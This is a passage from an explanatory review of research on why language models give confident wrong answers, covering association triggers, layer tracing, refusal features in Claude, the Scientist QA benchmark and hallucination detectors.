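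In one example, OLMo-7B completes a passage about a successful singer who was born in New York and whose name starts with "El". Elvis Crespo would fit, but the model writes Elton John, who was born in England. Adding the sentence "He never watched the Lion King" makes Elton John even more likely despite the word "never", apparently because he wrote songs for that film. The answer contradicts the prompt, so Maynez and colleagues would call the error intrinsic. But the association behind it comes from pretraining, as with BART's false nationalities.

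Sun and colleagues measure the strength of a trigger with an association score:

score = ln(probability of the answer when the prompt contains the trigger / probability of the answer across all prompts)

A score of zero means that the trigger makes no difference. If triggers act independently, their scores add up, which is the same as multiplying their effects on the probability. These invented numbers show how that could produce the error:

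| Words in the prompt | Effect on "Elton John" | Score | Effect on "Elvis Crespo" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "singer" | × 2 | 0.69 | × 2 | 0.69 |
| "born in New York" | None | 0 | × 5 | 1.61 |
| "Lion King" | × 20 | 3.00 | None | 0 |
| All three | × 40 | 3.69 | × 10 | 2.30 |

If each name starts with a probability of 1%, Elton John ends up with 40% and Elvis Crespo with 10%. Without the film, Elton John would have only 2%, and the right answer, Elvis Crespo, would be more likely. Real triggers can't be fully independent, because one more that tripled Elton John's probability would raise it to 120%. Sun and colleagues offer the sum as an intuitive picture, not a rigorous account.

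The scores also distinguish two kinds of error. If the wrong answer scores far higher than the right one, the model will be confidently wrong, as with shortcuts and overshadowing. If the two scores are about equal, and especially if both are near zero, the model is close to guessing, as with a birthday that rarely appears in its training data.

Sun and colleagues also derive a reason why common triggers tend to have more influence than rare ones. In a simplified model, the training signal for an association has an upper limit proportional to the product of how often the trigger appears and how far the model's predictions are from the true frequencies. A trigger that appears in one passage out of 10, with predictions off by one percentage point, therefore has twice the limit of a trigger that appears in one passage out of 1,000, with predictions off by 50 points. Rare associations can stay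 badly wrong because they contribute little to training.

### Searching for the trigger

A prompt of 30 tokens has more than a billion possible triggers, too many for Sun and colleagues to test. Their algorithm first makes 512 variants of the prompt by replacing random tokens with others that the model represents similarly, such as "died" or "married" for "born". It then scores each token of the original prompt by how often the model gives the wrong answer when that token is present. It keeps the 20 best tokens, then repeatedly extends each candidate by one token and keeps the 20 best combinations.

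To test the results, the researchers kept half of each prompt's tokens and filled the gaps with random tokens or with text from another language model. They then measured how often the same wrong answer came back:

| Model | Tokens chosen by the new algorithm | Tokens chosen by the best older method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | 46.5% | 19.8% |
| OLMo-7B | 42.5% | 27.5% |

The comparison favors the new algorithm because the test measures whether tokens bring the answer back in many different prompts, and the algorithm searches for tokens that do. The older methods estimate how much each token matters within a single prompt. The algorithm did worse than its average on biographies, where the error came back 29% of the time for Llama-70B and 17.3% for OLMo-7B.

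In one of the clearest cases, GPT-4o was asked to summarize a paper from its web link and instead described the much better-known paper that introduced the Adam training method. Fragments of the link, including the digits "141", triggered the error. GPT-4o still named the Adam paper when random tokens from several languages replaced the rest of the request.

The researchers changed the prompts and reran the models, so this is good evidence that the trigger words cause the answer. It doesn't show which part of the network links those words to the answer, or where the model learned the link.

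For the second question, Sun and colleagues searched Dolma, OLMo-7B's training corpus. For each trigger, they calculated the share of documents containing it that also contained the wrong answer. In the Corvane example, that share would be 60% for Voss and 4% for Osei. The shares correlated with how often the model reproduced the error, with a coefficient of 0.72. The examples came from tasks as different as biographies and computer code, so some of the correlation may reflect differences between tasks. The researchers didn't remove any documents and retrain the model, so they haven't shown that these documents caused the errors. Many of the documents may be accurate, like an article about Elton John's songs for *The Lion King*.

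### Which layers hold the association?

A language model passes text through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3 8B). *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association* tested whether co-occurrence and facts depend on different layers by fine-tuning Llama 3 and Gemma models on 20 pairs of invented facts. In one pair, Copperton is the capital of Andoria and is famous for its lion.

One version of the training text stated each fact directly, in ten different wordings. The other only implied it. For example, it might say that Copperton is green, that two other cities are red and blue, and that the capital of Andoria is green. All three cities then appear equally often with Andoria, so co-occurrence can't reveal which is the capital. These were the results for Llama 3 8B:

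| Training text | Simple questions | Multiple choice | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the facts | 100% | 58.2% | 38.8% |
| Implies the facts | 100% | 98.8% | 92.5% |

The models trained on direct statements had mostly learned which words appear together. They gave "Copperton" about the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as after "The capital city of Andoria is".

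Zhang and colleagues then undid the fine-tuning layer by layer. In the models trained on direct statements, answers to simple questions depended mainly on changes in the middle layers. Those changes had no effect on reasoning tasks, which depended on the lowest third of the layers. In the models trained on implied facts, even answers to simple questions depended on the lowest third.

Undoing a change is an intervention, so the experiment shows that the models needed those changes to answer. But co-occurrence pointed to the right answer here, so the test doesn't show that the middle layers produce errors like "Voss". Twenty pairs of facts added by fine-tuning may also affect different layers from facts learned over trillions of tokens.

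The researchers proposed two changes to training. One was to use text that implies facts instead of stating them. The other was to reset some of the parameters during training on ordinary text, which erases the co-occurrence statistics and lets the model learn the facts themselves. Both changes helped models use new facts to answer indirect and multi-step questions. The researchers tested them by adding facts to trained models, not by pretraining models from scratch.

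Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, separated the network's attention from its feed-forward parts, which process each token separately. They trained a two-layer model on sequences in which a certain token was followed half the time by the right answer for that sequence and half the time by a noise token that was the same in every sequence. The right answer also appeared earlier in the sequence. The full model predicted the noise token about half the time. When they removed the second layer's feed-forward part, the model gave the right answer a probability of about 98%.

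Something similar happened in Pythia-1B, an ordinary pretrained model. After "Madrid is located in", simplifying part of a feed-forward layer raised the probability of "Spain" from 7.9% to 30.0% and cut that of "the" from 49.9% to 2.7%. But "the" isn't a false answer, since the sentence could continue "the center of Spain". The experiment shows that a common word pair can make a more informative answer less likely, but it is weaker evidence about false statements.

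These two studies don't point to a single location, partly because they define "association" differently. Zhang and colleagues count a learned link between a country, the word "capital" and a city as co-occurrence. Chen and colleagues treat recalling such a fact as reasoning, and use "association" for predictions that depend only on the last token.

A later paper, *When Do Hallucinations Arise?* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), examines when such links form, describing a model's knowledge as a network of linked entities. Early in training, memorized links override information in the prompt. Later in training, frequently used multi-step routes collapse into direct links. A model might then go straight from "Corvane" to "Voss", skipping the step that distinguishes a founder from a chief executive.

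### Following an error through the layers

Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, tried to find the layer at which an error becomes established. In one example, the prompt calls for Elon Ganor, a less famous figure in technology, but the model answers Elon Musk. They attribute the error to a strong link from "Elon" and "tech" to "Musk", which outweighs the rest of the name.

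Their method combines several existing tools. It identifies influential parts of the network, uses changes to the model's activations to measure how its internal representation drifts, and applies Sun and colleagues' algorithm to find the words responsible. The result is a map of each layer in which links of different strengths connect concepts. A score then summarizes the map:

score = total strength of the correct links / total strength of all active links

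If the links to Ganor had a strength of 2 and those to Musk a strength of 3, the score would be 2/5, or 0.4.

Bhatia and colleagues track this score across layers and mark three points. At the first, a rival answer appears and the score starts to fall. At the second, the rival becomes stronger than the correct answer. At the third, which they call the commitment layer, the score has collapsed and the rival is stable. In a Qwen 3 example with an ambiguous word, the correct meaning was related to rivers, but a meaning related to money began competing with it at layer 15. The model had settled on the wrong meaning by layer 28.

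The paper describes the commitment layer as a point of no return. Showing this would require correcting the activations before and after that layer and finding that only the earlier corrections fixed the answer. The paper suggests such interventions as future work and acknowledges that it hasn't causally isolated the competing pathways.

Lower scores correlated with higher error rates (−0.863), but some of this correlation probably follows from how the score is defined. The score depends on which links lead to the right answer, and those links are supposed to determine the output, so a final layer dominated by wrong links is nearly the same thing as a wrong answer.

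The researchers also rated how faithfully their maps explain a model's behavior. On Gemma 2 9B, the maps scored 0.79, compared with 0.59 for the next best method. But part of this rating depends on whether the explanation leads to the correct conclusion, which is an odd requirement when the model's conclusion was wrong. Many of their examples are also misreadings of ambiguous words, such as taking a bass at a concert for a fish. The Ganor case is closer to the errors that skewed training text produces.

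### How a familiar name switches off refusal

A strong link can explain which wrong name a model gives, but not why a chatbot gives a name instead of saying that it doesn't know. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, investigated this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model. They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognizable concept. They used the copy to trace how features strengthen or weaken each other, then tested the results by changing activity in the original model.

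Given an unfinished sentence about the sport played by Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the model wrote "Pickleball". When it was asked in a chat, its reply was an apology that it could find no definitive record of him. In chats, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen that group. Features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, so the model answers "Basketball" when asked about Michael Jordan.

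Strengthening the known-answer features in the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Weakening them in the Jordan question sometimes produced words that suggested uncertainty. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) found similar signals for known and unknown entities. Adjusting those signals could make a model refuse questions about entities it knew or invent details about ones it didn't. Both studies provide causal evidence because they changed the model's activations, whereas the probes for changed facts only read them.

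Lindsey and colleagues also examined an error that occurred without intervention. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he didn't co-write. When asked about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it said it couldn't confidently name a paper. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active for Karpathy, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude refuse to answer. His familiar name had apparently switched off the refusal even though the model didn't have a correct answer ready.

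This explains why the model answered, but not why it chose that paper. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it was a plausible guess, because both Karpathy and the paper are well known in deep learning, but they didn't trace the link between the two.

This account of the mechanism is also incomplete. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the model refuse to answer the Jordan question, and the changes that worked were much larger than the features' normal activity. The researchers estimate that their tracing method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published cases are among the successes.

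A similar mechanism might help explain why refusal training worked poorly in Wang and colleagues' surname experiment. A familiar surname could suppress refusal even if the full name was new to the model. Researchers could test this by checking whether known-name features become more active for unknown people as the correlation gets stronger.

### Can a corpus search find the source?

When the training corpus is open, researchers can also search it for the text behind an answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that compares an OLMo model's answer with the model's full training data (4.6 trillion tokens for the 32-billion-parameter model). The tool finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the data, keeps those that are long or contain unusual words, and shows up to ten documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer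 of typical length.

Such a search may well find the source of a falsehood that a model copies word for word, such as a business directory entry that wrongly names Paul Reyes as Corvane's chief executive. The source is harder to find when the wording has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code in which the names had been changed. In longer passages, the changes broke the text into short fragments that many documents shared, and the true source no longer ranked first.

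The Voss error is harder still, because no page contains the false claim. Suppose a model writes "The chief executive of Corvane, Hanna Voss, said". One accurate page contains "The chief executive of Corvane, Daniel Osei", and another contains "the founder of Corvane, Hanna Voss". The tool could match "The chief executive of Corvane," to the first page and "of Corvane, Hanna Voss," to the second. Because these matches overlap, it would highlight them as one stretch, as if a single page contained the false claim. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) notes that merging matches can create a passage that never occurs in the corpus. A user would have to open the documents to see that both are accurate.

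Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of an answer or as evidence that it is true. Even when a page matches exactly, the model may have learned the claim from other pages that word it differently. Influence functions estimate more directly how much each training example affected an answer, but Liu and colleagues think they require too much computation to use on trillions of tokens.

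A more direct test is to delete the suspected pages and retrain the model, as Kandpal and colleagues did with a smaller model. For Corvane, researchers could train one model without many of the pages that name Voss but not Osei, and another without the same number of unrelated pages. If only the first model answered "Osei", the pages about Voss would be a cause of the error.

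## Do models make these errors when they know the right facts?

A model may have learned that Daniel Osei runs Corvane and still answer "Hanna Voss". Researchers look for cases like this by testing the same fact twice, once on its own and once in a question where a stronger association suggests a different answer. If the model gets only the first question right, missing knowledge probably doesn't fully explain the error.

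An early experiment showed that knowing a true fact could cause an error. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, asked three models whether one sentence followed from another. For example, "George Bush lived in Texas" doesn't imply "George Bush is a politician from Texas." The models were about twice as likely to wrongly say that the second sentence followed if they had separately judged it to be true. They had apparently answered whether the second sentence was true instead of whether the first implied it.

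### Competing associations

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain mathematically how a model can have the right fact and not use it. In their main example, a model must choose which of two physicists, Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein, a description refers to. The description could fit either man except for the detail that this person did *not* formulate the theory of special relativity. The answer is Fermi, but a model may choose Einstein because so much text connects him with the theory.

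In this account, a prompt activates "keys", which are clues such as the words "special relativity". Each key can lead to several "tasks", such as recalling who formulated the theory or ruling that person out. The model's answer combines all the pairs of keys and tasks:

probability of an answer = sum over all pairs of (weight of the pair × probability of the answer given that pair)

A pair's starting weight is its frequency in the pretraining corpus. The theorem compares a shortcut pair, which leads to the wrong answer, with a rarer pair that leads to the right one:

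P(wrong) / P(right) ≳ (frequency of shortcut pair / frequency of correct pair) × (P(wrong, given shortcut pair) / P(right, given correct pair)) ≳ 1

The symbol ≳ means "roughly at least". Suppose the shortcut pair is 30 times as frequent as the other pair, and each pair leads to its own answer 90% of the time. Einstein is then 30 times as likely as Fermi and gets about 97% of their combined probability.

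The theorem assumes that only two keys and two tasks matter, that neither pair often leads to the other's answer, and that the shortcut pair favors its answer at least as strongly as the correct pair favors the right one. Its most important assumption is that the prompt doesn't change the relative weights of the two keys or the two tasks. If the words "did not" can't move any weight toward Fermi, frequency decides the answer, and the shortcut is by definition the more frequent pair. The theorem therefore shows what happens when a model gives the deciding clue no extra weight, but it doesn't explain why a model would do that.

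Hu and colleagues think this assumption fits clues that rarely appeared together in training. A model that had often seen them together could have learned which one matters. They also relax the assumption by letting the prompt multiply or divide each pair's weight by up to a factor B. The shortcut is then sure to keep the greater weight if its frequency advantage is more than B². A 30-fold advantage is enough if B is 3 (a threshold of 9), but the right answer could win if B is 6 (a threshold of 36).

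The proof also drops a factor that compares the share of each key's use in training that involves these two tasks. If that factor were small, the model could still give the right answer even though that answer's pair was rarer. The theorem is best read as a sketch of how frequency could cause such errors.

The same explanation applies to everyday choices, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. A model that answers "walk" has used the distance but not the fact that the car has to be there. On 500 such questions, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 36.4% for DeepSeek V3.2. These errors are poor decisions rather than false statements, so the test on scientists is more relevant to factual errors.

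### Two scientists and one deciding fact

That test, Scientist QA, has 2,925 questions. Hu and colleagues collected profiles of 9,090 scientists with Wikipedia pages, removed the names and used software to find pairs with similar careers. Gemini then wrote a description that broadly fitted both people in a pair and added one fact that ruled out one of them.

In one question, the model must choose whether Edward Witten or Albert Einstein is the theoretical physicist who became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society but never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The answer is Witten. In separate conversations, the model answers two check questions, one on whether Einstein won the prize and one on whether Witten did. The models couldn't search the web, so a model that gets both right has shown that it can recall the facts needed to choose Witten.

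| Model | Reasoning | Error rate | Share of errors with both check answers right | Error rate when both check answers were right | Error rate when at least one was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.8% | 57.6% | 7.9% | 34.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 10.3% | 53.0% | 6.2% | 37.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.9% | 60.7% | 19.0% | 39.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.2% | 36.3% | 2.6% | 28.9% |
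| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 2.5% | 78.1% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 3.1% | 80.4% | 2.6% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Off | 37.2% | 55.1% | 34.5% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | On | 10.6% | 45.3% | 6.0% | 27.9% |

In six of the eight settings, most errors occurred on questions where the model had answered both check questions correctly. It got both wrong in at most 5.5% of its errors, so complete ignorance of the deciding facts explains few of them.

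However, the share of errors made with both check answers right is easy to misread. It is highest for Gemini, the most accurate model, because Gemini answered both check questions correctly for about 97% of the pairs, so almost any error it made would fall into that group. The error rate when both check answers were right is a better measure, and for Gemini it was under 3%. Every model did much worse when it had missed a check question, except DeepSeek without reasoning, which did badly either way.

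Reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek a lot, perhaps because it let them go through the relevant facts before choosing. It helped GPT-5.2 only slightly, and Gemini made more errors with high reasoning (92) than with low (73).

### Did the models really know the facts?

The check questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model can get them right by guessing. Random guessing would get both questions for a pair wrong as often as it got both right. DeepSeek without reasoning got both right for 1,741 pairs and both wrong for only 51, so it clearly wasn't guessing at random.

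Educated guesses are harder to rule out. DeepSeek answered about 79% of the individual check questions correctly. If it had guessed each one independently with that accuracy, it would have got both questions right 62% of the time, close to the actual 60%. Two correct answers may reflect good guesses about what is typical of such scientists. Asking each check question several times, in different words, would give a better idea of what the model knows.

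Hu and colleagues also tested the models with both scientists' profiles in the prompt. Six of the eight settings then produced no errors, and the highest error rate was 3.4%, for DeepSeek without reasoning. The models could evidently compare two people and apply a word like "never" when given the facts. They seem to struggle mostly with recalling the facts and applying them within a single question. This makes it less likely that they simply overlook the negation, although the profiles also gave them more evidence for the right answer.

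The version with profiles can't show whether the answer key is correct, because the questions came from those same profiles. If a profile omitted an award, the answer key would be wrong, and a model that read the profile would make the same mistake. All eight settings missed the same ten questions, including one about an award that separates the chemists Jennifer Doudna and Frances Arnold. Hu and colleagues attribute these ten to shortcuts the models share, but an incomplete profile could produce the same pattern. Errors made after two correct check answers are stronger evidence, because the model's answers then contradict each other regardless of the facts about the award.

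### Fame doesn't explain the errors

In all eight settings, models made errors less often when the wrong scientist was more famous than the right one. If models preferred whichever name was more common, they would be expected to make more errors in those cases. Hu and colleagues scored fame using the length, page views and external links of each person's Wikipedia page. For Claude with low reasoning, the error rate was 17.4% when the wrong scientist was more famous and 34.2% in the other cases. For GPT-5.2 with high reasoning, the rates were 8.2% and 13.5%.

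Another result suggests why. When a model missed exactly one check question, it made more errors if the missed fact was the one that ruled out the wrong scientist. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning made errors 46.0% of the time when it missed that fact and 31.8% of the time when it missed the fact about the right scientist. Models probably know more about famous people, so they may be better at ruling them out. For example, a model that knows Einstein won a Nobel Prize can reject him without knowing much about Witten.

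Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is a link between a particular person and a particular award, institution or role. In the Corvane example, the error would depend on how strongly the model links Voss with the words "chief executive", not on how often it has seen her name. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't measure those links. The pretraining corpora of all four models are closed, so nobody outside the companies can count how often each scientist appears with each award. Running the questions on an open model such as OLMo and counting those pairs in its corpus would test the explanation more directly.

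### Taking words out of the question

Tong and colleagues looked for the words in a question that lead a model to choose the wrong person. In one example, a model must choose between the musicians Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. The question mentions Warner Bros. Records, which fits both, and says that the musician was not associated with the All-Stars, which rules out Clapton. The model chooses Clapton anyway. Tong and colleagues suggest that it links the record label more strongly with him than with Stewart.

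Llama 3.1 8B got 461 of 1,084 Scientist QA questions wrong (43%), even though it had shown that it knew both facts that decided each answer. Guessing would get 50% wrong. Keywords were then "removed" one at a time by replacing each one's internal representation with an average one. For wrong answers, this changed the model's preference between the two scientists by 0.45 on average, compared with 0.04 for removing unrelated words of the same length. For correct answers, the changes were similar, at 0.50 and 0.00, so heavy dependence on a keyword isn't in itself a sign of error.

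The direction of the effect is more revealing. For 91 of the errors, Tong and colleagues identified one keyword that favored the wrong scientist and another that favored the right one. They removed each in turn and sampled ten answers:

| Keyword removed | Answers naming the right scientist | Answers naming the wrong scientist |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9% | 60.9% |
| The one favoring the wrong scientist | 52.4% | 44.7% |
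| The one favoring the right scientist | 15.4% | 83.5% |
| Both | 25.9% | 70.5% |

Removing unrelated words instead of the misleading keyword left the share of correct answers at 38.0%, so the misleading keywords did cause some of the errors. But even without them, the model was right only about half the time, no better than guessing between two names. Before any words were removed, it already named the right scientist in more than a third of its samples, which means many of these errors were not consistent.

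Tong and colleagues' classification of the errors suggests that they have several causes. Among errors on facts the model had seemed to know, they attributed 57% to distracting context, 26% to unstable answers and 15% to missing knowledge. They also developed a method for detecting errors by removing keywords.

### Keywords that belong to one person

Tong and colleagues tested whether the model tied keywords to particular people by having it describe each scientist's awards, education, field, occupation or positions. For the questions the model had got wrong, the keyword appeared in 41% of descriptions of the person whose profile contained it and 8% of descriptions of the other person. They take this as evidence that the model can tie a detail to one person even when it fits both.

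The test shows that the model associates details with people, but not that those associations lead it to wrong answers. The paper drew its keywords from details that distinguished the two profiles, according to its appendix. If only one of two scientists won an award, a model with accurate information should mention the award more often for the winner. The gap was also nearly as large for the questions the model answered correctly.

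Right and wrong answers differed more clearly in how keywords combined. In questions the model got wrong, 19.3% of keyword pairs pulled strongly in opposite directions, compared with 13.7% in questions it got right. This fits the idea of competing associations, though the difference is modest.

### Changing how often a fact appears with a person

In Tong and colleagues' training experiment with invented people, three models shifted toward whichever person had appeared more often with a shared fact. The design also shows that this shift can happen even when the facts that determine the right answer are available.

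Each person appeared in 40 training sentences. For each pair of people, one institution appeared in 2 sentences about the right person and 2 to 28 about the rival. A second institution had the opposite pattern. The test prompt supplied short biographies of both people, including the facts that decided the answer. Both biographies named the same one of these institutions, so it was no help in choosing between the two people.

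Even so, the models gave the rival a higher relative probability when the prompt named the institution that had appeared more often with the rival in their training data. The researchers repeated the series of imbalances three times for each model, and the effect tended to grow with the imbalance in all nine series. The scores are differences in average log probability per token, which can be converted into ratios. At the greatest imbalance, changing the institution multiplied the rival's relative probability by about 1.76 per token of the name for Ministral-3, 1.26 for Qwen2.5 and 1.07 for Llama-3.2.

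These models are small, with about 3 billion parameters each, so it is still an inference that the same process explains GPT-5.2's errors.

### Newer models and other subjects

Gemini's low error rates should be interpreted cautiously because Gemini helped write the questions, which may favor facts it handles well or phrasing that suits it. Hu and colleagues therefore warn against using the results to rank Gemini against the other models. They rely instead on the finding that all four models made errors even after answering the check questions correctly.

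The pattern may extend beyond scientists. On 1,500 similar questions, GPT-5.2 chose the wrong athlete 7.2% of the time, the wrong musician 9.6% and the wrong building 17.4%. It answered the check questions correctly for 85% of the pairs in each group, but the paper doesn't report how many of the errors involved those pairs.

Companies have since released newer models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, which were included in the test on Vietnam's provinces. On a project page, Hu and colleagues show one later failure, in which GPT-5.5 Instant chose Einstein over Fermi. One answer can't establish an error rate, and they warn that hidden instructions and earlier conversations can affect results in a chat window. The rates for the four original models shouldn't be taken as estimates for current ones.

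### Answering without a list of names

Scientist QA names the wrong answer in the question and requires a choice. In ordinary use, someone asking who runs Corvane wouldn't normally suggest Voss, and a chatbot could say it wasn't sure. But a list of options can also help. Calderon and colleagues found that reverse questions, such as which band first played at a certain club, were harder for most models than direct ones when the models had to produce the answer. With multiple-choice options, the reverse questions were no harder. The forced choice could therefore make error rates higher or lower than in free writing.

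There is good evidence that models also fail to use what they know when they answer freely. In Calderon and colleagues' test, more than 70% of GPT-5.2's failures involved facts it had stored but couldn't reliably recall. When reasoning models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they had missed, but only 5% to 20% of the facts the test had not counted as stored. If reasoning mainly produced better guesses, the two recovery rates should have been closer.

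Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave models the first token of the correct answer. For Corvane, that might be "Daniel", and the model would have to add "Osei". They tested 16 open models with up to 72 billion parameters on three sets of English questions. When the answer had at least two tokens, giving the first one corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. A random first token lowered accuracy.

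The hint also reveals part of the answer. "Daniel" rules out Voss and most other people, so a model might complete the name without knowing who ran the company. The hint corrected about two-thirds of errors when the right first token had been the model's second to fifth choice. It corrected fewer than a third when that token had ranked below the top thousand, and some of those corrections may have been informed guesses.

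Sok and colleagues separated recognition from guessing by comparing correct beginnings of answers with wrong ones that suggested the same type of answer and had been equally likely beforehand. The models continued the correct beginnings more confidently. Most of the errors that the hint corrected also disappeared in at least some attempts when the models reasoned before answering. But searching through possible first characters without knowing the answer helped little, because the models still favored their own wrong beginning.

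Small changes in context can also make a model miss a fact it usually gets right. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that small open models answered correctly every time, then added a short introduction before each one. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In another, a student called Bob is taking a hard test and only needs to pass.

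Some answers became wrong, and between 10% and 40% of those errors had certainty above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The confident errors also tended to recur across the two versions. For Mistral on trivia questions, they overlapped by 28%, compared with 5% for randomly chosen errors. The story about Bob may encourage mediocre answers because Bob doesn't need a high score, but the child's request gives the model no such reason to answer wrongly.

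None of these three studies of free answers checked whether a more frequent association had displaced the right one. Kang and Choi compared frequencies for GPT-J's free answers, but they didn't test whether the model knew the right answer. Researchers could do both with an open model by taking the errors that disappear when the model reasons first, then counting how often its training text links the subject with the wrong answer and with the right one.

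## What detects or prevents these errors?

A detector flags answers likely to be wrong so a system can check or withhold them. Prevention methods change the training text, the training method or the way a model answers. Shortcut errors such as "Voss" are harder to detect and prevent than random guesses, because the association that produces the wrong answer can also make the model confident in it.

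### When repeated answers agree

Many detectors ask a model the same question several times and look for disagreement. To measure semantic entropy, for example, software groups the answers by meaning and calculates

entropy = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of answers in each group. Suppose a model answers the question about Corvane's chief executive ten times. If it names Hanna Voss eight times and Daniel Osei twice, the entropy is 0.50. If it names Voss all ten times, the entropy is 0, which is also the result if it names Osei all ten times. Pesaranghader and Li conclude that entropy fails completely on errors that a model repeats with high confidence.

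One suggested measure is expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bands by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy across the bands. If a model's confidence averages 92% in one band but only 75% of those answers are right, the difference for that band is 17 points. The measure can show that a model is overconfident in general, but not which answers in a band are wrong, and it requires a set of questions with known answers.

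Hu and colleagues compared several kinds of detector on Scientist QA, the test in which a model chooses between two similar scientists. All of them judged the same answers from Llama 3.1 8B. Tong and colleagues later added their own detector, which removes keywords from the question:

| Detector | AUROC on all questions | AUROC where the model knew the deciding facts |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between samples (three methods) | 0.528–0.580 | 0.518–0.593 |
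| Patterns in internal activations (three methods) | 0.569–0.657 | 0.573–0.730 |
| Keyword removal | 0.794 | 0.910 |
| Check against full profiles, one-sided version | 0.809 | 0.717 |
| Check against full profiles, contrasting the two scientists | 0.987 | 0.926 |

The methods based on disagreement were barely better than chance. Hu and colleagues attribute this to confident errors, but that may be only part of the reason. In the 91 errors that Tong and colleagues examined most closely, the model still named the right scientist in more than a third of its samples, so its answers did vary. If they vary about as much when the model is right, even frequent disagreement can't distinguish errors from correct answers.

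The profile check did best, but it had a large advantage because the researchers had written the questions from those same profiles. Outside a test, a system would first have to find a reliable document about each person. The result is good evidence that external facts can expose these errors, but a fact-checker might not reach 0.987 in ordinary use.

### Removing keywords to expose an error

The detector from Tong and colleagues relies on right and wrong answers changing differently when a keyword is removed from the question. In the question about Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart, "Warner Bros. Records" makes the model more likely to answer Clapton, and "All-Stars" makes it more likely to answer Stewart.

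The software first measures how far the model prefers its chosen answer to the alternative, using the average log probability per token of each name. It then removes the keywords one at a time and records each change. Next, it removes an influential keyword and repeats the test on those that remain. These invented numbers show the pattern the researchers expect:

| Step | Model first chose Clapton (wrong) | Model first chose Stewart (right) |
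|---|---|---|
| Full question | Clapton ahead by 0.6 | Stewart ahead by 0.5 |
| Remove the most influential keyword | Without "Warner Bros. Records", Stewart ahead by 0.4 | Without "All-Stars", Clapton ahead by 0.1 |
| Remove the other keyword too | Level | Level |

When the model's answer is wrong, removing the misleading keyword leads it to the right answer, which then depends heavily on "All-Stars". When the answer is right, removing "All-Stars" mostly leaves the model without a clear answer, so removing a second keyword changes little. A classifier learns to tell these patterns apart from examples of right and wrong answers.

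The AUROC of 0.910 applies to questions where the model had passed a check on the deciding facts. Users don't normally run such checks, so 0.794 is a better guide to how well the detector would do on questions like these. After training only on questions about scientists, the detector scored 0.931 on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. The researchers found similar patterns with Mistral and Qwen models. On school math problems the detector scored about 0.75, probably because a mistake in a long calculation rarely depends on one keyword.

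One drawback is the number of tests. A question with ten keywords could need 10 in the first round and 90 in the second. Using the model's attention or gradients to choose which keywords to test reduced the work and barely changed the score, which was 0.906 or 0.905 on the known facts. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings and an alternative answer for comparison. In an open question about Corvane, the software would need Osei as a candidate answer before it could measure how strongly the model favored Voss. For some open-ended tests, Tong and colleagues used another language model to generate the alternative.

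### Four types of error

Tong and colleagues argue that no detector works best everywhere because errors fail at different points. They define four types and match each with the detectors that should suit it:

| Type | What goes wrong | Suitable detector | Share of Scientist QA errors | Share of TriviaQA errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge deficit | The model hasn't learned the answer | Disagreement or internal activations, or documents if available | 43% | 37% |
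| Wrong knowledge | The model has learned a false answer | Comparison with documents | 5% | 48% |
| Context distraction | The model knows the answer, but other words in the question favor a rival | Keyword removal | 35% | 11% |
| Unstable inference | Two answers are nearly tied, so small changes decide between them | Disagreement or internal activations | 15% | 2% |

If a model has learned from business directories that Paul Reyes runs Corvane, its knowledge is wrong. If it has learned about Osei but answers "Voss" because of the company's name, the error is closer to context distraction.

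Error types and detectors match less closely than they appear to in the table. Keyword removal had its highest score, 0.949, on TriviaQA, where context distraction accounted for only 11% of errors. Either the detector also picks up other kinds of error, or the error labels are unreliable. Tong and colleagues assigned the labels afterward, using separate tests of the model's knowledge. They warn against comparing each type's share of errors between benchmarks or using the labels to choose a detector.

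Combining detectors may be more practical than choosing one. On the math problems, keyword removal scored 0.747, the best detector based on internal activations scored 0.806, and a combination scored 0.821.

Other tests are consistent with this division. Confidence-based detectors lost most of their ability to catch errors as surnames became stronger predictors. A probe trained on changed facts found outdated answers that general confidence measures missed.

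### How often do models guess?

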